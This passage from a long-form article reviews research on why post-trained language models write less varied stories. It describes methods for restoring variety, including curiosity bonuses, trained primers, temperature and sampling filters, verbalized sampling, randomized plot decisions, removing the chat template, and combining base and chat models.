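*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) encourages variety without comparing finished texts, by adding a small bonus to individual tokens during RLHF with PPO. A separate network predicts how the language model's internal representation of the text will change with the next token. The bonus grows with the network's error, so it disappears for familiar choices as the network learns. To avoid rewarding every word, the bonus applies only when the model chooses a token other than its most likely one, which happens about a fifth of the time.

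The bonus rewards text that the network predicts poorly, and a reader may not notice the difference. An unexpected adjective can earn the bonus as easily as an unexpected turn in the plot. When Sun and colleagues extended it to all tokens, summaries became no more varied and their quality score fell from 0.95 to 0.88. They also had models trained with the bonus continue 1,817 opening sentences from ROCStories, and the stories differed from one another more than those from models trained with plain RLHF. Most of that variety is across-prompt diversity, since each opening was different. In their other tests, models trained with the bonus generally still gave less varied output than models with supervised fine-tuning alone.

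In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) object to rewarding the stories at all. If training rewards the burial story for being original, the model will write it more often until it is no longer original. The group methods partly address this, since the story's reward falls as it becomes common. But the model may then only rotate among plots that were rewarded before.

Their alternative trains a second model to write a primer, a short piece of advice about how to approach the prompt, while the model that writes the answers stays unchanged. For the dog prompt, a primer might suggest starting from an object on the moon and working out who left it there. GRPO rewards a primer when the answers it leads to are good, differ from each other and differ from what the answering model would normally write. DARLING and the other group methods don't compare answers with the model's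 usual output, so the answers in a group can differ from each other and still all be close to what the model normally writes.

On NoveltyBench, Albalak and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt and counted those that were good, distinct and unlike the usual output. Primers led to 22.8 such answers on average. Training the answering model directly, with DARLING or a GRPO version of diversified DPO, gave 16.4 with one method and 7.6 with the other. Sampling more answers during direct training didn't close the gap. Some of the primer's lead comes from how the answers were counted, because it was trained for distance from the usual output and the other two methods were not. Most of the answers were also much shorter than a story. Since a primer is only text, it also worked with four commercial models that the researchers couldn't retrain, where it multiplied the number of distinct answers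 by 4.5 to 10 with no loss of quality.

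## Getting variety without retraining

The primers described above work with commercial models because they change only the prompt, but somebody has to train the model that writes them. People who can't train a model can still reword their request, and some can also change the temperature or combine two models.

### Temperature

The effect of a higher temperature depends on how widely the model spreads its probability at each step. Suppose a tuned model is writing the dog story. For the adjective describing the moon's surface, it gives "grey" a probability of 70 per cent and "dusty" 30 per cent. For the verb that settles the plot, it gives "befriends" 99.9 per cent and "buries" 0.1 per cent. At other steps only one word fits, and the model gives that word 99.9 per cent and spreads the remaining 0.1 per cent across 10,000 nonsense tokens.

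| Outcome | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dusty" instead of "grey" | 30% | 36% | 40% |
| "Buries" instead of "befriends" | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Nonsense instead of the word that fits | 0.1% | 18% | 76% |

At a temperature of 1.5, the dog still befriends the robot 99 times in 100, but the text is already becoming incoherent. Nonsense gains much more probability than the burial storyline because its 0.1 per cent is divided among thousands of tokens, and a higher temperature raises the probability of the least likely tokens by the largest factor.

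Software usually prevents this by discarding unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, such as 90 per cent. Min-p sampling keeps tokens with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability, such as a tenth. In this example, min-p would remove the nonsense at all three temperatures. If the software applies the temperature first, top-p would let some nonsense through at the two higher temperatures, because the word that fits would no longer reach 90 per cent by itself. Both filters would also remove "buries", so the dog would always befriend the robot.

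Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, choose where to apply a high temperature. For a partly written answer $x$, they define the risk of sampling the next token $v$ as

$$R(x) - \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[R([x,v])\big]$$

where $R$ is 1 if the model reaches the right answer by taking the likeliest token at every later step, and 0 otherwise. A small classifier learns to predict this risk. The software then takes the likeliest token at risky points and samples at a high temperature elsewhere. On three sets of mathematics problems, this gave a better balance of accuracy and variety than min-p, especially at high temperatures.

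Stories have no right answer, so a judge's score would have to replace $R$. If the judge scored the burial story slightly lower than the friendship story, the classifier might learn to label the choice of plot as risky, and the software would then pick the friendship plot every time.

Thennal D K and Hatzel tested the effect of temperature on whole narratives with their three small Olmo 3 models. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1, the self-similarity rate of the model with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fell from 99.2 to 76.9 per cent. The rates of the two preference-tuned versions barely changed, and top-p had no consistent effect. This fits the example above, in which a model that gives nearly all the probability to one plot hardly responds to temperature. But the tests stopped at 1, a common default, so they don't show what higher values would do.

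Users can't change the temperature of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT 5.5 when the model reasons before answering, according to *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

### Asking for several stories

A user can also show the model its earlier stories and ask for a different one, a method called negative prompting. Thennal D K and Hatzel gave each model all the earlier stories for a prompt, including those by other models in its group, and asked for a story as different from them as possible. The self-similarity rates fell, but the models' stories remained much closer to one another than to human ones. The test records only which of two stories is closer to a third, so it could miss a moderate gain in variety.

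Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers at once, each with a probability. Their prompt asks for five responses sampled at random, either from the full distribution or from its "tails", where each response has a probability below 0.10. The user can read all five or have software pick one.

The method follows from their view that a tuned model tends to give the most typical reply to whatever it is asked. A request for a coffee joke tends to produce one particular joke, but a request for a distribution of jokes should produce something like the range of jokes that the base model learned. They tested this with the names of US states. When they asked for one state at a time, the answers were mostly a few states, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed the states with probabilities, the average probabilities over ten trials closely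 matched how often each name appears in a large collection of training text.

This reasoning is less convincing for stories. There are only 50 states, but nobody can list all possible stories, and the probability of any particular 300-word story is far too small to write as an ordinary percentage. A "0.08" that a model writes beside a story is at best a guess about how common that kind of story is. The prompt may work simply because it asks for unlikely ideas.

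Verbalized sampling seems to work. Across ten models, it made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, measured by embedding distance. One test asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three published examples from the ordinary prompt, a woman called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. With verbalized sampling, a friend emails to say he is moving to Patagonia in one story, the last star in the universe goes out in another, and a DJ collapses behind his turntables in a third.

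Human raters saw a smaller difference. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the diversity of story pairs at an average of 2.74 with the ordinary prompt, 2.76 with a plain request for a list, and 3.06 with verbalized sampling. The standard version of verbalized sampling also lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models.

Later tests suggest that asking for probabilities adds little to asking for a plain list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two prompts on simple questions with many valid answers. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers, asking for all the answers covered 92.8 per cent of the valid ones, and also asking for probabilities covered 87.2 per cent. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, covering 93.8 per cent compared with 92.4 per cent without them.

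Geng and colleagues ran a test closer to fiction, with newer models and prompts that included story requests from WildChat. Plain lists often produced more variety than any of the earlier methods they tried, including verbalized sampling. They suggest this is partly because they tuned the length of the lists and partly because they collected up to 512 responses per prompt, whereas earlier studies collected about 8 to 32.

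List requests and negative prompting are similar in that the model has its earlier stories in context and can avoid repeating them. Their results may look so different partly because the studies made different comparisons. Geng and colleagues compared lists with other ways of prompting the same model, while Thennal D K and Hatzel compared models with people. A prompting method can make a model's stories much more varied and still leave them much less varied than those written by people.

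### Drawing the plot at random

Lists eventually run out. As a list gets longer, the model starts to repeat itself or write worse entries, and a second list from the same prompt may contain much the same ideas as the first. Gacha Decoding, which Geng and colleagues named after vending machines that dispense random toys, gets around this by building each story from a series of random choices:

1. The model names the decisions that will shape the story, such as its setting, main character and narrator.
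2. It lists several options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one.
3. It does the same for each later decision, listing only options that fit the choices already made.
4. It proposes several complete plans, the generator picks one, and the model writes the story.

Six decisions with eight options each give about 262,000 possible routes. Each choice also changes the later lists. If the generator puts the dog in a lunar prison, the next list might include a guard dog and a smuggler's dog, which might never appear in a list of complete plots.

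Geng and colleagues compared Gacha with other prompts on open-ended chat requests, using Claude Opus 4.8. They counted only responses whose quality was above 95 per cent of the model's usual average for the prompt. The table shows roughly how many Gacha responses it took to match the variety of 256 responses from each other method.

| Other method | Gacha responses needed to match 256 |
|---|---|
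| Plain lists | 55 |
| A random persona in each prompt | 23 |
| Verbalized sampling | 12 |
| A random string of characters in each prompt | 7 |

Gacha also improved results in tests on story requests. When asked for a horror story about a Singapore apartment, models produced second-person stories only with Gacha. Models that were better at following instructions gave more varied output with Gacha, even when their ordinary replies were less varied. The method still worked when the software always chose the most likely token, because the random choices came from outside the model.

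The fiction test probably overstates how much variety the method adds. It measured variety in eight features, including setting, main character, narrator and resolution, and the random decisions cover many of these. A habit that none of the decisions covers, such as opening every story with a smell, could persist despite the random draws. Gacha also needs more requests to the model, about nine for a story with six decisions.

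In *SimpleStrat*, Justin W., Yury O. and colleagues give an example of why outside randomness helps. When they asked a model to play rock paper scissors, it chose rock 99 times out of 100. Their method divides the possible answers into groups and samples across them. On creative writing, the method's output was about as varied at temperature 0 as at temperature 1.

A user can do much of this by hand, listing settings, characters and constraints and rolling a die to choose among them before each request. The results depend on the quality of the lists, and the user has to accept some awkward combinations. Someone who wants to be surprised could have software write the lists and make the draws. But involving a person may add variety, since stories in the experiment with chains of human and AI writers became more varied when a person wrote the plan.

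### Leaving out the chat template

People who run an open model themselves can also remove the chat template, the markers that surround the user's request and the reply. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared the full template with the bare instruction in five chat models, which wrote ten stories for each of 512 WritingPrompts prompts. Without the template, the average embedding distance between stories was 18 to 37 per cent larger. On two sets of prompts for very short stories, it more than doubled for some models.

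Replacing the markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", recovered only part of this variety. Yun and colleagues also found that the template makes the model's early token choices more certain, so the model may settle on a direction sooner. Higher temperatures didn't remove the effect.

The embedding distances don't show whether the extra variety is worth having. Without the template, a chat model may treat the request as text to continue and add more instructions or comments, which would also increase the distance. Yun and colleagues found that models did better on tests with strict instructions when the prompt had the same format as in training. People who use a chatbot through a company's website usually can't remove the template.

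### Writing with a base model

A more direct way to recover a base model's variety is to let it write part of the story. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B on WildChat prompts. Out of ten answers, the base model gave about eight different ones and the chat model fewer than three, but the chat model's answers had much higher rewards.

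Their method, BACo, switches between the two models within a single text. The chat model writes the first token. After each complete word, the software chooses which model continues:

- If the chat model's likeliest next token is punctuation or formatting, the chat model writes it.
- Otherwise, if the base model gives no token a probability above a set threshold, the base model writes the next word.
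- If the base model is more certain than that, the chat model writes it.

The text can end only where ending is the chat model's most likely continuation. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text and the output is more varied. The base model contributes most near the beginning, where a story usually introduces its characters.

Wang and colleagues report that BACo jointly improved diversity and quality by 21.3 per cent over the best other method that needs no retraining. Four expert annotators preferred BACo to the chat model for diversity of content in 77 per cent of comparisons on NoveltyBench and 58 per cent on WildChat. They also rated its answers higher for quality. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers paired two chat models instead, so the benefit must come largely from the base model.

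In longer stories, BACo produced more varied turning points and emotional arcs at similar quality. However, quality here meant how predictable the text was to the chat model, which says little about whether a story is any good. Sahu and colleagues later tested BACo on prompts from the same collection. These are their results for the chat model alone, followed by BACo:

| Model | Embedding distance | Plot difference | Writing score |
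|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.309 → 0.255 | 0.366 → 0.374 | 5.93 → 5.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.290 → 0.348 | 0.442 → 0.476 | 6.17 → 6.47 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.250 → 0.259 | 0.416 → 0.370 | 5.84 → 6.17 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.399 → 0.265 | 0.453 → 0.395 | 6.56 → 6.86 |

Only Qwen2.5 7B improved on all three measures, and two of the four models produced less varied plots. The writing usually got better, so BACo changed the stories, but not reliably in the intended direction. Wang and colleagues had compared the methods over a range of thresholds. Each result here appears to come from a single setting, so another threshold might have done better.

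In *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) switched between models less often. They trained a small language model to choose, every 50 tokens, whether the base, fine-tuned or preference-tuned version of a model should write next. To create the training data, they had each version write the next passage of a partial answer, completed each resulting text in 32 random ways and recorded which version led to the best average score.

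Across 18 tasks, this method beat other ways of combining models by an average of 12.9 per cent. It raised the diversity score for film reviews from 0.9 with the preference-tuned model alone to 17.4. On poems, however, it scored about 70, compared with 77.7 for the preference-tuned model alone. Only the small model that chooses between the combined models needs training, but most users are unable to train it.

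Running two models also takes more time and memory. In Wang and colleagues' unoptimised version, BACo took 22.9 seconds per answer, compared with 9.8 for the chat model, and used nearly twice as much memory. BACo also needs a public base model, which many developers don't release.

### Whether training has removed the missing stories

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, just by changing how the finished model is used. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* similarly found that simple changes to sampling or prompts weren't enough to fix the problem in book reviews and code.

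The main change Karouzos and colleagues tested was suppressing the model's reasoning, so their results don't show that other prompts would fail. They sampled the same prompt repeatedly, which is the hardest case for a model with a narrow range of output.

The strongest evidence against their claim comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested verbalized sampling on poems at each training stage of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu model. The base model had a diversity score of 45.4 per cent. With an ordinary prompt, the score fell to 20.8 per cent after SFT and 10.8 per cent after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the score after DPO was about 30 per cent, nearly three times as high. Only the prompt differed, so DPO can't have removed the model's ability to write those more varied poems, and mostly changed which poems it writes by default.

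Gacha Decoding supports the same conclusion, because the tuned model writes the lists of options and the random number generator only picks from them. BACo is not evidence either way, because its variety comes from a base model without post-training.

Verbalized sampling didn't recover all of the base model's variety, but some of what is missing may have been bad poems. Karouzos and colleagues are still right about the default. Someone who types "write a story about a dog on the moon" into a chatbot will get the usual kind of story unless the developer has built one of these methods into the product.
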